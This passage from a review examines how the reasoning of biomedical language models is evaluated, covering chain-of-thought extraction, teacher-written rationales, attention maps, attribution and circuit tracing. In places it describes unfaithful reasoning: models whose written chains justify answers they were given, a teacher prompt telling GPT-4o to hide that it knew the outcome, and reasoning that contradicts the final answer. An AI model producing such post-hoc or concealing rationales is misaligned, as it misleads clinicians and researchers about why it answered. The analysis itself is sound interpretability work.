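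Developers have since moved from prompting models for reasoning to training them to produce it at length, as with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, treats the study of a model's reasoning as equivalent to explainable AI. It describes three ways to evaluate the written reasoning: clinicians score it with a rubric, a program compares it with a reference chain, or a second language model is used to grade it.

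An assessment of a model's written reasoning can depend on which text the reader sees. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long "thinking" passage and then a shorter account in its answer. In one test in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), the two scored about the same for factual accuracy (86 and 87 out of 100), but the thinking passage scored 68 for completeness and the answer scored 55.

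### Turning prose into a path

Reading every rationale takes specialists a lot of time, and two accounts of the same mechanism may share few words. Reasoning-chain extraction turns the text into separate steps that a program can compare with each other or with a graph. The developer can prompt the model to write its reasoning as entities and relations, or a second program can split ordinary prose into single claims and convert each one into a triple.

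*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first way in a tool for people who develop medical models. The tool deals with clinical diagnosis, but most of the procedure would also work for drug mechanisms. GPT-5-mini answers 530 diagnostic exam questions and returns a set of paths with each diagnosis. Xiang and colleagues ask for paths because free text may be incomplete or unfaithful. But the model writes the paths on request, just as it would write free text, so the format makes them easier to compare but no more faithful.

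The tool then looks up each entity in iBKH, a knowledge graph that combines 18 biomedical sources. It first looks for a node with exactly the same name. If there isn't one, it converts the entity's name and the node names into embeddings and takes the closest node if their similarity is at least 0.9 out of 1. If no node is that close, a language model reads the question and picks one of the nearest candidates.

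Next, the tool needs something to compare the model's paths with. It finds the shortest paths in iBKH from the diseases and symptoms in the question to the correct diagnosis, and a language model removes the ones that don't suit the case. The comparison between these reference paths and the model's paths can show three kinds of error:

| Error | When the tool counts it | Needs the correct diagnosis? |
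|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model's paths omit a concept from the reference paths, and the graph connects that concept to the correct diagnosis but not to the model's | Yes |
| Relation | The model steps from one concept to another, and the graph has no route between them | No |
| Branch | The model steps from a concept that leads to the correct diagnosis to one that doesn't | Yes |

The last column is a serious obstacle for discovery. Nobody knows the correct answer for a new hypothesis, so only the relation error would be available. That error would also be hard to interpret, since a step the graph doesn't support might be a mistake or the discovery itself.

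A "route" can also be indirect. The tool can follow the edge between a disease and its symptom in either direction, so two unrelated diseases that both cause fever are connected. But a missing edge can make the tool report an error where there is none. In one of the paper's examples, the tool reports that GPT-5-mini often left out fever and wrongly diagnosed an infection. By the tool's definition, these are missing errors only if the graph has no route from fever to those infections. Fever is a common sign of infection, so some of these errors may come from gaps in the graph. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete graph can distort the results.

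Xiang and colleagues' evaluation shows that developers like the tool, but not that it finds real medical errors. Two AI developers who had helped with the design each worked through an example. Six other people who work in AI, two associate professors and four students, tried the tool for about half an hour and gave interviews. They agreed that it suited the way they debug models. The paper doesn't report any clinicians checking whether the errors were real.

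The two developers tested their findings outside the tool. The first added to the prompt a few solved cases in which a patient with fever or similar symptoms turned out not to have an infection. This corrected all eight mistakes he had traced to the pattern, and overall accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. The second did the same for itching caused by a disease elsewhere in the body, and accuracy rose to 85.5%. These gains are useful, but neither developer tried unrelated solved cases for comparison, so the improvement may not be due to the specific patterns.

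### What extraction loses and adds

A triple holds less information than a sentence, so extracting triples from prose can discard the details that make prose attractive. The first three rows below are invented sentences about benazepril. The last is a real match from a system called MedReason.

| In the text | After extraction | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Benazepril probably lowers blood pressure at usual doses | Benazepril, treats, hypertension | The hedge and the dose |
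| Benazepril does not interfere with adrenaline | Benazepril, interferes with, adrenaline | The negation |
| ACE raises the level of angiotensin II | ACE, associated with, angiotensin II | The direction of the effect |
| Bilateral optic disc swelling | Abnormality of the optic disc | The swelling, and that it affects both eyes |

Negation is important in diagnosis, but it is lost if extraction keeps only the names of findings and diseases. In the antibiotic example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rules out a kidney infection because the patient's back isn't tender over the kidneys. The extracted names would link tenderness to kidney infection as if one supported the other. VeriLLMed mainly uses relations such as "parent of", "resembles" and "presents", none of which can express that a finding rules out a disease. It also concentrates on diseases and symptoms, so a version for biomedical discoveries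 would have to add drugs, genes and proteins. Matching errors there could easily confuse a receptor with the gene that codes for it, or a drug with its metabolite.

Extraction can also add content. Xiang and colleagues use a language model to find the entities in each question because exam questions often imply a symptom without naming it. This makes extraction more complete, but some of the entities are the extractor's inferences. If this also happens with a chain of reasoning, the extractor may fill a gap that the original model left, making the chain look sounder than it was. Anyone checking the extracted claims against evidence should therefore keep the original sentence next to each triple.

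### Training models to write chains from graphs

Specialists have written few worked examples of biomedical reasoning, so several groups generate them with a large "teacher" model, often from knowledge-graph paths. They then train a smaller "student" model on these examples.

*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses paths in a knowledge graph, PrimeKG, to generate chains of reasoning for clinical questions. Its program takes a question with its correct answer, finds the entities of both in the graph, and collects the shortest paths between them. GPT-4o selects up to three relevant paths for each pair of entities, then writes a chain of reasoning from the question, the answer and the paths. A language model then tries to answer the question from the chain alone, and the program discards the chain if the answer is wrong. It kept 32,682 of 45,725 chains.

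Models trained on these chains did better on medical exams. Llama 3.1 8B's average score across eight benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 51.2%, compared with 49.9% after training on chains from HuatuoGPT-o1, an earlier project that used no graph. Doctors in seven specialties also compared chains from the two projects and preferred MedReason's in every specialty, which is good evidence that its chains are plausible and some evidence that they are accurate.

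One of the paper's examples shows that a model can give a correct answer with incorrect reasoning. The question asks which drug to add for a woman with diabetes who feels full early and vomits food she ate hours before. The student correctly chooses dapagliflozin, and the paper labels its reasoning accurate. But the text puts dapagliflozin in the wrong drug class, says that semaglutide blocks the GLP-1 receptor when it activates it, and attributes the vomiting to high blood sugar. HuatuoGPT-o1 chooses the wrong drug, but its text classifies dapagliflozin correctly and gives the more likely cause of the vomiting, slow stomach emptying. Extraction might hide the student's mistake about semaglutide, since the triple "semaglutide, acts on, GLP-1 receptor" is true.

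*BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to discovery, explaining how a genetic variant leads to a disease. Its system reads both DNA and text. According to *GenoMorph* (2026), a DNA model called Evo2 converts the sequence into a list of numbers, a trained layer translates these into the form the language model uses for words, and the result goes into a reserved place in the prompt. The language model first learns to imitate examples of reasoning and then improves by reinforcement learning.

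The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) presents this training as a way to ensure that the model understands the biology and doesn't just memorise patterns. *AI for Biologists* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. BioReason's disease questions describe the gene and its pathway in words, and the language model alone reached 90% on them, with little difference when the DNA model was added. The written steps may therefore come from the description in the prompt, even where the model appears to interpret the sequence. The sequence clearly matters on a different task, deciding from the DNA whether a variant is harmful, where the language model alone scored 49% and adding Evo2 raised this to 80%.

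### Reasoning written after the answer is known

MedReason's teacher model is given the answer before it starts reasoning. The same is true of the teacher in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Vinh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a clinical system that uses the diagnosis codes from one hospital visit to predict whether a patient will have a given disease at the next. The teacher, GPT-4o, receives the codes, some paths from PrimeKG and the true outcome. Its instructions are to reason as if it did not know the outcome, never to mention having been given it, and not to assume that it is correct. However, the program then discards every chain that reaches a different conclusion.

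Wang and colleagues use this design to avoid invented or medically wrong steps, which language models often produce when they reason without constraints. In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o reasoned without a graph and reached the wrong conclusion about steroids for a severe lung condition. A teacher that already knows the answer, like a textbook author writing a worked solution, is less likely to argue for something false, and the paths give it real facts to use.

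The difficulty is that the student won't have the answer when it has to write. Let *x* be the facts in the question, *y* an answer and *r* a chain of reasoning. A student that imitated the teacher's chains perfectly would write a given chain with probability

$$P(r\mid x)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,T(r\mid x,y)$$

*P(y | x)* is how often the answer *y* goes with the facts *x* in the training data, and *T(r | x, y)* is the probability that the teacher writes the chain *r* when told that the answer is *y*. The formula is equivalent to picking an answer according to how often it goes with those facts, then writing the case for it.

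Suppose 100 patients have the same diagnosis codes, and 30 of them have the disease at the next visit. The teacher has to write an explanation of why the disease was likely to persist or return in those 30, and of why the same codes pointed to recovery in the other 70. A model that imitated the teacher perfectly would generate an argument for the disease 30% of the time and against it 70% of the time. Each argument might sound convincing, but nothing in the codes would justify choosing one over the other.

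Students may learn to work out answers from the reasoning steps as well as to justify them, because they write the steps before the answer and each word can affect what follows. The formula describes the finished texts and is compatible with either process. The risk that students learn only to justify answers is smaller for exam questions, where the facts usually point to one answer, than for forecasts or new drug hypotheses, where the facts leave the matter open.

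MedReason's filter doesn't remove the risk, because it tests whether a reader can get from the chain to the answer. A chain that ends by stating the answer, as the prompt requires, passes easily. The filter in the disease-prediction system checks only the last line.

Wang and colleagues' results are mixed. They report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who will have the disease above one who won't, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on 1,000 visits raised Llama's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, about level with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, at 0.69. Without the graph it reached 0.66, so the paths seem to help. But when the model predicted heart disease and stroke in people with diabetes from a different hospital system, training raised its accuracy from 40% to 77% and its AUROC only from 0.52 to 0.53. Wang and colleagues explain that training had mainly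 changed how readily the model predicted disease. The model still wrote an explanation for each patient, though it could hardly distinguish those who would have the disease from those who wouldn't.

Two medical experts compared the trained model's explanations with the untrained model's in 115 cases and preferred the trained model's at least 94% of the time for clarity, relevance and correctness. They could see the true outcome, and the trained model's predictions were right far more often, so they may have preferred its explanations partly because its answers were right. The paper doesn't include a better test, which would compare three student models: one trained on reasoning chains written with access to the answer, one on chains written without it, and one on answers alone.

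*DrugReason* (2026) describes a drug-discovery system that predicts how a drug relates to a disease or to another drug. For each pair, the system gathers definitions from PrimeKG and graph paths found with K-Paths. During training, GPT-4o adds four kinds of written rationale without being shown the correct answer. A router sends each piece of text to one of two small language models, which predicts a relation, and the system averages the predictions. With Llama as the small model, accuracy on drug–disease pairs rose from 43% with the names alone to 68%.

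Withholding the answer from the teacher model helps only if the model didn't learn it in training. GPT-4o's training data probably covers many of these drugs, so the answer may still influence the reasoning it writes. One prompt is also worded as a request for the mechanism "connecting" the two entities, which encourages a justification even if the drug does nothing for the disease.

The written rationales may not have contributed much. Llama scored between 44% and 53% on drug–disease pairs when given only the rationales, compared with 57% when given plain definitions. The ablations remove the router and the exchange of information between the two models, but not the rationales. The small models learn to output only a label, and GPT-4o isn't used after training. A user therefore sees the definitions, the paths and how the router assigned them, but no chain of reasoning behind the prediction.

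### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A model that reasons before it answers can still give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. Moëll and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 clinical exam questions. It answered 93 correctly, and a clinician on the team reviewed the seven mistakes. One question concerned a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile. The model's reasoning reached the correct option, that part of the pancreas had formed in the wrong place and was squeezing the bowel, but the model then selected a different option, that the bowel had never opened properly.

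Moëll and colleagues recommend showing clinicians both the reasoning and the answer, because in this case the reasoning might have led clinicians to the right diagnosis. This precaution is sensible and supports the claim that written reasoning is useful. But the reasoning doesn't explain the model's answer, because it leads to a different diagnosis.

Moëll and colleagues saw this mismatch only once, but it may be more common. If the reasoning supports a wrong option and the model then picks the right one, the answer counts as correct and there is little reason to check the reasoning closely. They did find the reasoning sound in the successful cases they analysed, but they concentrated on the mistakes. It can also be hard to tell what a long text concludes. Elsewhere in the paper, they classify the baby's case as a fixation on the wrong diagnosis, which contradicts their account of the mismatch.

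Long reasoning may be a sign of a wrong answer. The reasoning averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones, although there were only seven wrong answers. MedReason's filter suggests a more direct check, in which a second model could choose an answer from the reasoning and flag any difference from the first model's answer. This would also work for a new drug hypothesis, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it would catch only cases where the reasoning openly disagrees with the answer.

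## The view that explanations must come from inside the model: attention maps and attribution

A language model's written reasoning can contradict its answer, as DeepSeek-R1's did in the case of the vomiting baby. Language models calculate both the reasoning and the answer from long lists of numbers called activations, and some researchers conclude that only these numbers can show what produced the answer.

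A reader can't tell from the text whether a model answered "hypertension" because of benazepril's mechanism or because of the "-pril" in the drug's name. A researcher might be able to tell if they could measure how much those letters contributed to the answer.

Attention weights take the least extra computing to obtain, because the model already calculates them. Attribution methods take more computing and estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Some newer methods look for the concepts a model uses between the input and the answer.

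### How attention works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model calculates three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of each token *j*, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

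$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The product *q · k* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The fraction, called softmax, makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to 1. In most language models, *j* can only be the token itself or an earlier one.

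In this example, the numbers are invented and each word of the sentence "Benazeprilat inhibits ACE" is one token. The query for "ACE" is (2, 0, 1, 1), so *d* is 4 and the model divides each product by 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benazeprilat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| inhibits | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
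| ACE | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights. The output for "ACE" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or (0.76, 0.33). The model adds a version of this output to the vector for "ACE", so that vector then also holds information about the drug and what it does.

### Heat maps and rollout

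A heat map shows the weights as a grid, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. Darker cells stand for larger weights. In the row for "ACE", the cell under "benazeprilat" would be dark and the cell under "ACE" itself would be pale. The map shows only the weights, not the values or what later steps do with the output.

A model also produces many such maps, because each layer runs several sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, list 28 layers with 24 heads each for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, which makes 672 maps for every input. Anyone who shows just one map can choose the one that looks most biologically plausible.

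The map for a late layer can also mislead, because by then each token's vector contains information from other tokens. Suppose the second-layer attention weights for "ACE" are 0.8 on "inhibits" and 0.1 each on "benazeprilat" and "ACE" itself, so the drug seems unimportant. If the first-layer weights for "inhibits" were 0.9 on "benazeprilat" and 0.1 on itself, much of the information that "ACE" receives from "inhibits" came from the drug.

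Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, accounts for this. It multiplies the weights along each route through the layers and adds the products. If "ACE" has the weights in the table in the first layer, the drug's total is 0.1 directly, 0.8 × 0.9 through "inhibits" and 0.1 × 0.67 through "ACE" itself, or about 0.89. The full method also mixes in a map where every token attends only to itself, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives.

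*Multimodal graph attention network for COVID-19 outcome prediction* describes a clinical system that multiplies the weights of two layers to show how strongly each patient's representation depends on patients two steps away in a graph.

Rollout still leaves out the values, and it can be almost unrelated to simpler summaries of attention. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with the average and maximum attention weights in the same models and found that it explained at most 5.4% of the variation in either. Two researchers could therefore publish quite different attention maps of one model without either making a mistake.

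### Attention in biomedical systems

*Critique of impure reason* proposes two frameworks for clinical models. In the simpler one, a language model only converts patient notes into a table, and decision trees, whose rules a reader can follow, make the prediction. In the other, a language model derives diagnostic rules from clinical guidelines, and a symbolic solver (a program that applies explicit if-then rules) uses them to diagnose the patient. A clinician would see the solver's chain of inferences along with the language model's attention weights and written reasoning.

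The review presents both frameworks as theory and tests neither. The solver's chain would faithfully explain the diagnosis, since the solver makes the diagnosis. The attention weights and written reasoning would have to explain the rules, and they might not do so faithfully. The design would also be hard to transfer to discovery, because no guidelines exist for undiscovered mechanisms.

Most of the working systems that drug researchers have built with attention are graph neural networks, not language models. These networks update each node's vector from those of its neighbours, and the attention weights set how much each neighbour counts. *AMFGNN*, for example, describes a network that connects each drug to the drugs most similar to it and learns a weight for each connection. A large weight points to an analogy between two drugs, much like the analogies that provided most of the support for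 Himmelstein and colleagues' epilepsy predictions.

The drug-response system in *drGT* averages the attention weights between drugs and genes over all heads, and its developers check the five highest-ranked genes for each drug against outside evidence. This is a sensible way to test plausibility, meaning whether the weights pick out relevant biology. To test faithfulness, they would have to remove those genes and see whether the prediction changed.

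Other papers interpret the weights after the fact. In *MFDA*, which predicts drug interactions, the developers picked calcidiol at random and found a large weight between it and calcipotriol. They describe the two as different types of drug and attribute the weight to six shared neighbours. But both drugs are forms of vitamin D, and the weight came from a graph of similar drugs, so their chemical similarity may be enough to explain it.

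*Heterogeneous network drug-target interaction prediction model based on graph wavelet transform* compares five attention mechanisms in an otherwise unchanged network. All five predicted drug targets about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.966. If the mechanisms weight the graph differently, accuracy gives little reason to prefer one set of weights as the explanation. *Drug repositioning with adaptive graph convolutional networks* acknowledges that AdaDR, its drug-repurposing network with attention, still lacks explainability.

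### Whether attention explains a prediction

The main dispute dates from 2019 and concerns LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should produce a different prediction. They trained networks with a single attention layer on several tasks, including using hospital discharge summaries to detect diabetes and to distinguish acute from chronic anemia.

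Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the network had given most weight to "waste". When they moved that weight to "was", the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

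The three-token example shows how a token with a large weight can contribute little to the output. If the drug's value changes from (1, 0) to (0.01, 0) and the weights stay the same, the heat map still shows 0.67 on "benazeprilat", but the drug adds only 0.007 to the output, while "inhibits" adds 0.24. The drug's weight still has an indirect effect, because the weights add up to 1 and a large one leaves less for the other tokens. Language models often give large weights to the first few tokens of a text regardless of their meaning, a pattern called the attention sink. Dangal and Shakya excluded one of their measurements because the attention sink distorted it so badly.

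Jain and Wallace also compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. For the hospital tasks, the rank correlations were between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlations with the gradient rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anemia. In an LSTM, the vector at each position can contain information from the whole text, so the weight on "insulin" may also reflect other words.

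Diabetes was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that attention offers one explanation rather than the only one, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

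Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network to copy the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. It succeeded to a fair extent. For diabetes, its F1 matched the original's at 0.775, although the average difference in attention was 0.41 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. They then gave each network's weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own:

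| Weights supplied to the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights clearly highlighted useful words for diabetes, but the alternative weights were just as useful for anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention contains information about the input but warn against treating it as the only faithful explanation of a prediction, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

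### Tests on current models

Later experiments on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, mostly support the sceptics. Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences one at a time from prompts with yes-or-no questions and measured how much each model's answer shifted. The open models' attention maps were very similar, with one map typically explaining 90% of the variation in another (median r² of 0.90). But one model's average attention typically explained half a percent or less of the variation in how another model responded to the deletions. Since the maps are so similar, a model's own map would probably not explain much more. Some mismatch is inevitable, because a deletion can push the answer towards yes or no, while attention weights are never negative.

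*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a model is told not to use a certain word. Where the word was hard to avoid, the model's average attention to it was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and its average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. Attention weights show where information could flow from, but they don't show what the model does with that information.

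Dangal and Shakya directly increased the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. Prediction did not improve overall, but inserting commas at clause boundaries did help. They infer that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. They checked the increase only for nearby tokens, so it may have been smaller over the longer distances where they found no benefit.

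The result closest to discovery comes from Geneformer and scGPT, transformers that process the activity of genes in single cells instead of words. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, found that attention mostly reflects which genes are active together, which a biologist can calculate without a language model. A large weight between two genes is therefore not a reliable sign that one regulates the other. The weights did contain known biology, with protein interactions in early layers and gene regulation in late ones. But they predicted the effects of disrupting a gene less well than simple statistics about individual genes, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.81 to 0.88. Switching off the heads that seemed to represent regulation did not make the model's predictions worse.

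Attention did better in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), which tested explanations of predictions, such as the risk of death, made from hospital data. The most consistently faithful method combined each attention weight with its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the weight changes slightly. This corrects for the problem in the three-token example, because changing the weight on a near-zero value barely changes the output. The method was about as faithful as integrated gradients, a leading attribution method, and about 15 times faster.

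### Scoring the parts of the input

Attribution methods ask how the output depends on the input, whatever the attention weights are. A gradient alone can miss an important word if the output has levelled off. Suppose that a model's score for "hypertension" rises from 0 to 1 as the signal from the word "ACE" goes from zero to half strength, and then stays at 1. At full strength the gradient is 0, although the whole score comes from that word. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

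$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

*F* is the model's output, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the word scores 1, as it should. The scores for all parts of the input add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline. The method assumes that the baseline contains no information, though even a blank text may carry some information for a model. It also assumes that the model's outputs are meaningful at the points between the baseline and the input, which correspond to no real text.

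Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are parts of the input. The score for part *i* is its average effect when the parts arrive one by one, over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

There are *n* parts, *S* contains those that arrive before *i*, and *v* is the model's output for a given set. Suppose that a prompt can include two statements, and the model gives these probabilities for "hypertension":

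| Statements in the prompt | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "Benazepril inhibits ACE" only | 0.3 |
| "ACE raises blood pressure" only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The statement about benazepril adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The statement about blood pressure adds 0 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. Together they account for the rise of 0.8. Deleting each statement in turn from the full prompt would give 0.8 and 0.6, which counts their joint effect twice. The drawback of Shapley values is that a prompt of 20 sentences has more than a million combinations, so tools such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

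These calculations also depend on what replaces the removed parts. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) measured how far a prediction fell without the highest-scoring words. For the best Shapley-type method on a test of logical relations between sentences, deleting the words caused a drop of 0.664, while replacing each with a mask marker caused a drop of 0.598. On clinical triage notes, the scores found the words that mattered. The model was more confident of an emergency with only the top-scoring words than with the whole note, because the rest of the note weakened their effect.

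*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts how the model's output changes when someone alters the input. The definition also requires that the model was trained on such altered inputs. Most language models aren't trained on texts with passages removed. If such a model changes its answer when a sentence is deleted, the cause may be the missing fact or just that the text has become unusual.

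Newer methods score better on such tests. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives of the output, outperformed attention rollout and integrated gradients on models that included Llama 3.1 70B. One test copied activations from a text that contained the evidence into one that didn't, then checked whether the evidence was among the five highest-scoring tokens.

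### Editing a graph to explain a model

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that changes the output. For a system that reads a knowledge graph, the change could be removing a few nodes or edges. Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025), in *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, built a method for finding such explanations in a graph of bioinformatics software. Their fine-tuned Llama model had to list the programs that take data from a database to a finished analysis, so the explanations concern research tools rather than drug mechanisms.

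Their program gives each node and edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts the masks to find a small edit that changes the graph's meaning as much as possible. It measures the change in meaning by comparing the words in text versions of the graph before and after the edit. The search does not use the language model, which receives the edited graph only at the end.

Given the full graph of one pipeline, the model listed four programs: Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop and Gffcompare. Given the edited graph, its list overlapped with the first by only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the edit had removed three of the four programs from the prompt, so a different list is hardly surprising.

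Wang, Chen and Kabir also report that the removed programs had average attention weights below 0.002, and take this as evidence that attention weights don't show what matters. Weights that small may be normal, since the average in a 500-token prompt is 0.002. When they instead removed the nodes with the highest attention, the overlap fell almost as far, to 0.14. A more informative version of the test for drug discovery would search for the smallest edit that makes the model itself withdraw its proposal.

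### Features and circuits

Highlighted words can't show whether a model combined them into a concept such as "enzyme inhibitor". That concept, if the model uses it, exists only in the activations, and one activation usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. In its simplest form, it converts a vector of activations *x* into a much longer vector *f* and back again:

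$$f=\max(0,\;Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=W'f+b'$$

Training adjusts *W*, *W′* and the two constants so that *x̂* stays close to *x* while nearly all entries of *f* are zero. Each entry, called a feature, then ideally stands for one concept. *PSF-Med* (2026) applies this method to MedGemma 4B, a medical model for images and text, to study why the model changes some answers when a question is reworded. Of about 16,000 features, around 77 are active for each token, and the reconstruction fails to capture 0.54% of the variation in the activations.

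Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, 2026). Just ten features preserved up to 87.8% of an image model's performance. A language model could describe features in words, but these descriptions are still guesses about what a feature represents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that methods trained on labelled examples often do better than autoencoders in practice.

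It is also hard to tell which features matter for an answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features with SHAP and integrated gradients, then altered each feature to measure its effect. The scores correlated only modestly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. A researcher could use the scores to shortlist features, but not to decide whether a feature counted for or against a drug.

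Circuit tracing goes further and looks for the route from input to answer. It builds a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for part of the original network, and draws an attribution graph for one prompt. An edge's strength is the source feature's activity multiplied by its influence on the target (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026). The graph explains the original model only to the extent that the replacement works the same way.

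Circuit tracing can find intermediate steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. For instance, a model may first have to identify Texas to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort features into groups, which is slow for people to do. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 such prompts. The same test would suit benazepril well. If features for ACE and angiotensin II were active between the drug's name and "hypertension", and suppressing them changed the answer, that would be good evidence that the model had used the mechanism.

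*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) applies a related method to Geneformer and scGPT, switching off one feature and measuring how the features in later layers change. Earlier work had found that both models' features represent pathways and protein interactions but contain very little information about which genes control which. A circuit shows how the model processes data, so a link between two features need not correspond to any link between genes in a cell.

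### Practical limits

Most of these methods require access to the model's activations, which the companies behind the best-known models don't provide. Those models include GPT-4, which wrote the hypotheses in DrugReX, and GPT-4.1, one of the models that guided TESSERA. Chlenski and colleagues report that users can get at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens from the GPT-4 and Gemini models they tested, and not even those from the Claude and GPT-5 families. Outsiders can still delete parts of the input and compare the answers.

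Some researchers study an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues found that two models often agree on an answer for different reasons. Across eleven models, the median r² was 0.72 for the answers, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. The stand-in did better when one sentence clearly supported the answer. Qwen 2.5 14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time in the third of prompts where the support was clearest, and 47% of the time in the rest. A new drug hypothesis usually depends on several pieces of weak evidence, so it probably resembles the prompts where the stand-in did worse.

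Even with an open model, the attention maps for long inputs are too large for anyone to read in full. The discharge summaries in the anemia task averaged 2,188 tokens. For a text of that length, each of the 672 attention maps in Llama 3.2 3B would contain about 2.4 million weights. Averaging the maps makes a picture that fits on a page, but it hides any single head that did something important.

Even a perfectly faithful map of tokens does not identify a mechanism. *Critique of impure reason* gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts influenza with a strong weight on "blocked nose", which a clinician can interpret because the link between symptom and disease is already known. When a link between a drug and a disease is new, there is no such knowledge to rely on. Dark cells for "benazepril" and "hypertension" in the map would look the same whether the model had represented the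 drug as a treatment for high blood pressure or as a cause of it, so a pharmacologist could not use them to choose an experiment.

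## The view that claims should be checked, however the model reached them

A pharmacologist who wants to know whether benazepril lowers blood pressure can measure blood pressure. The result will be the same whether a model proposed the drug because it inhibits ACE, because its name ends in "-pril" or by luck. Some researchers conclude that people should judge a model's hypothesis by the evidence for it, not by how the model reached it. On this view, an explanation is useful if it lists steps that someone can check, even if the model never used them.

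In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the distinction between the context of discovery, which covers how someone comes to think of a hypothesis, and the context of justification, which covers the evidence for it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it accounted for the compounds that benzene forms, not because of the daydream. Similarly, the case for fish oil is the same whether Swanson started from blood viscosity or added it later.

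The two contexts are not completely separate, though. If a model proposes a link because it has read the paper that reported it, that paper can't be used as evidence that the model predicted the link. This problem affects several of the experiments below.

### Validation instead of explanation

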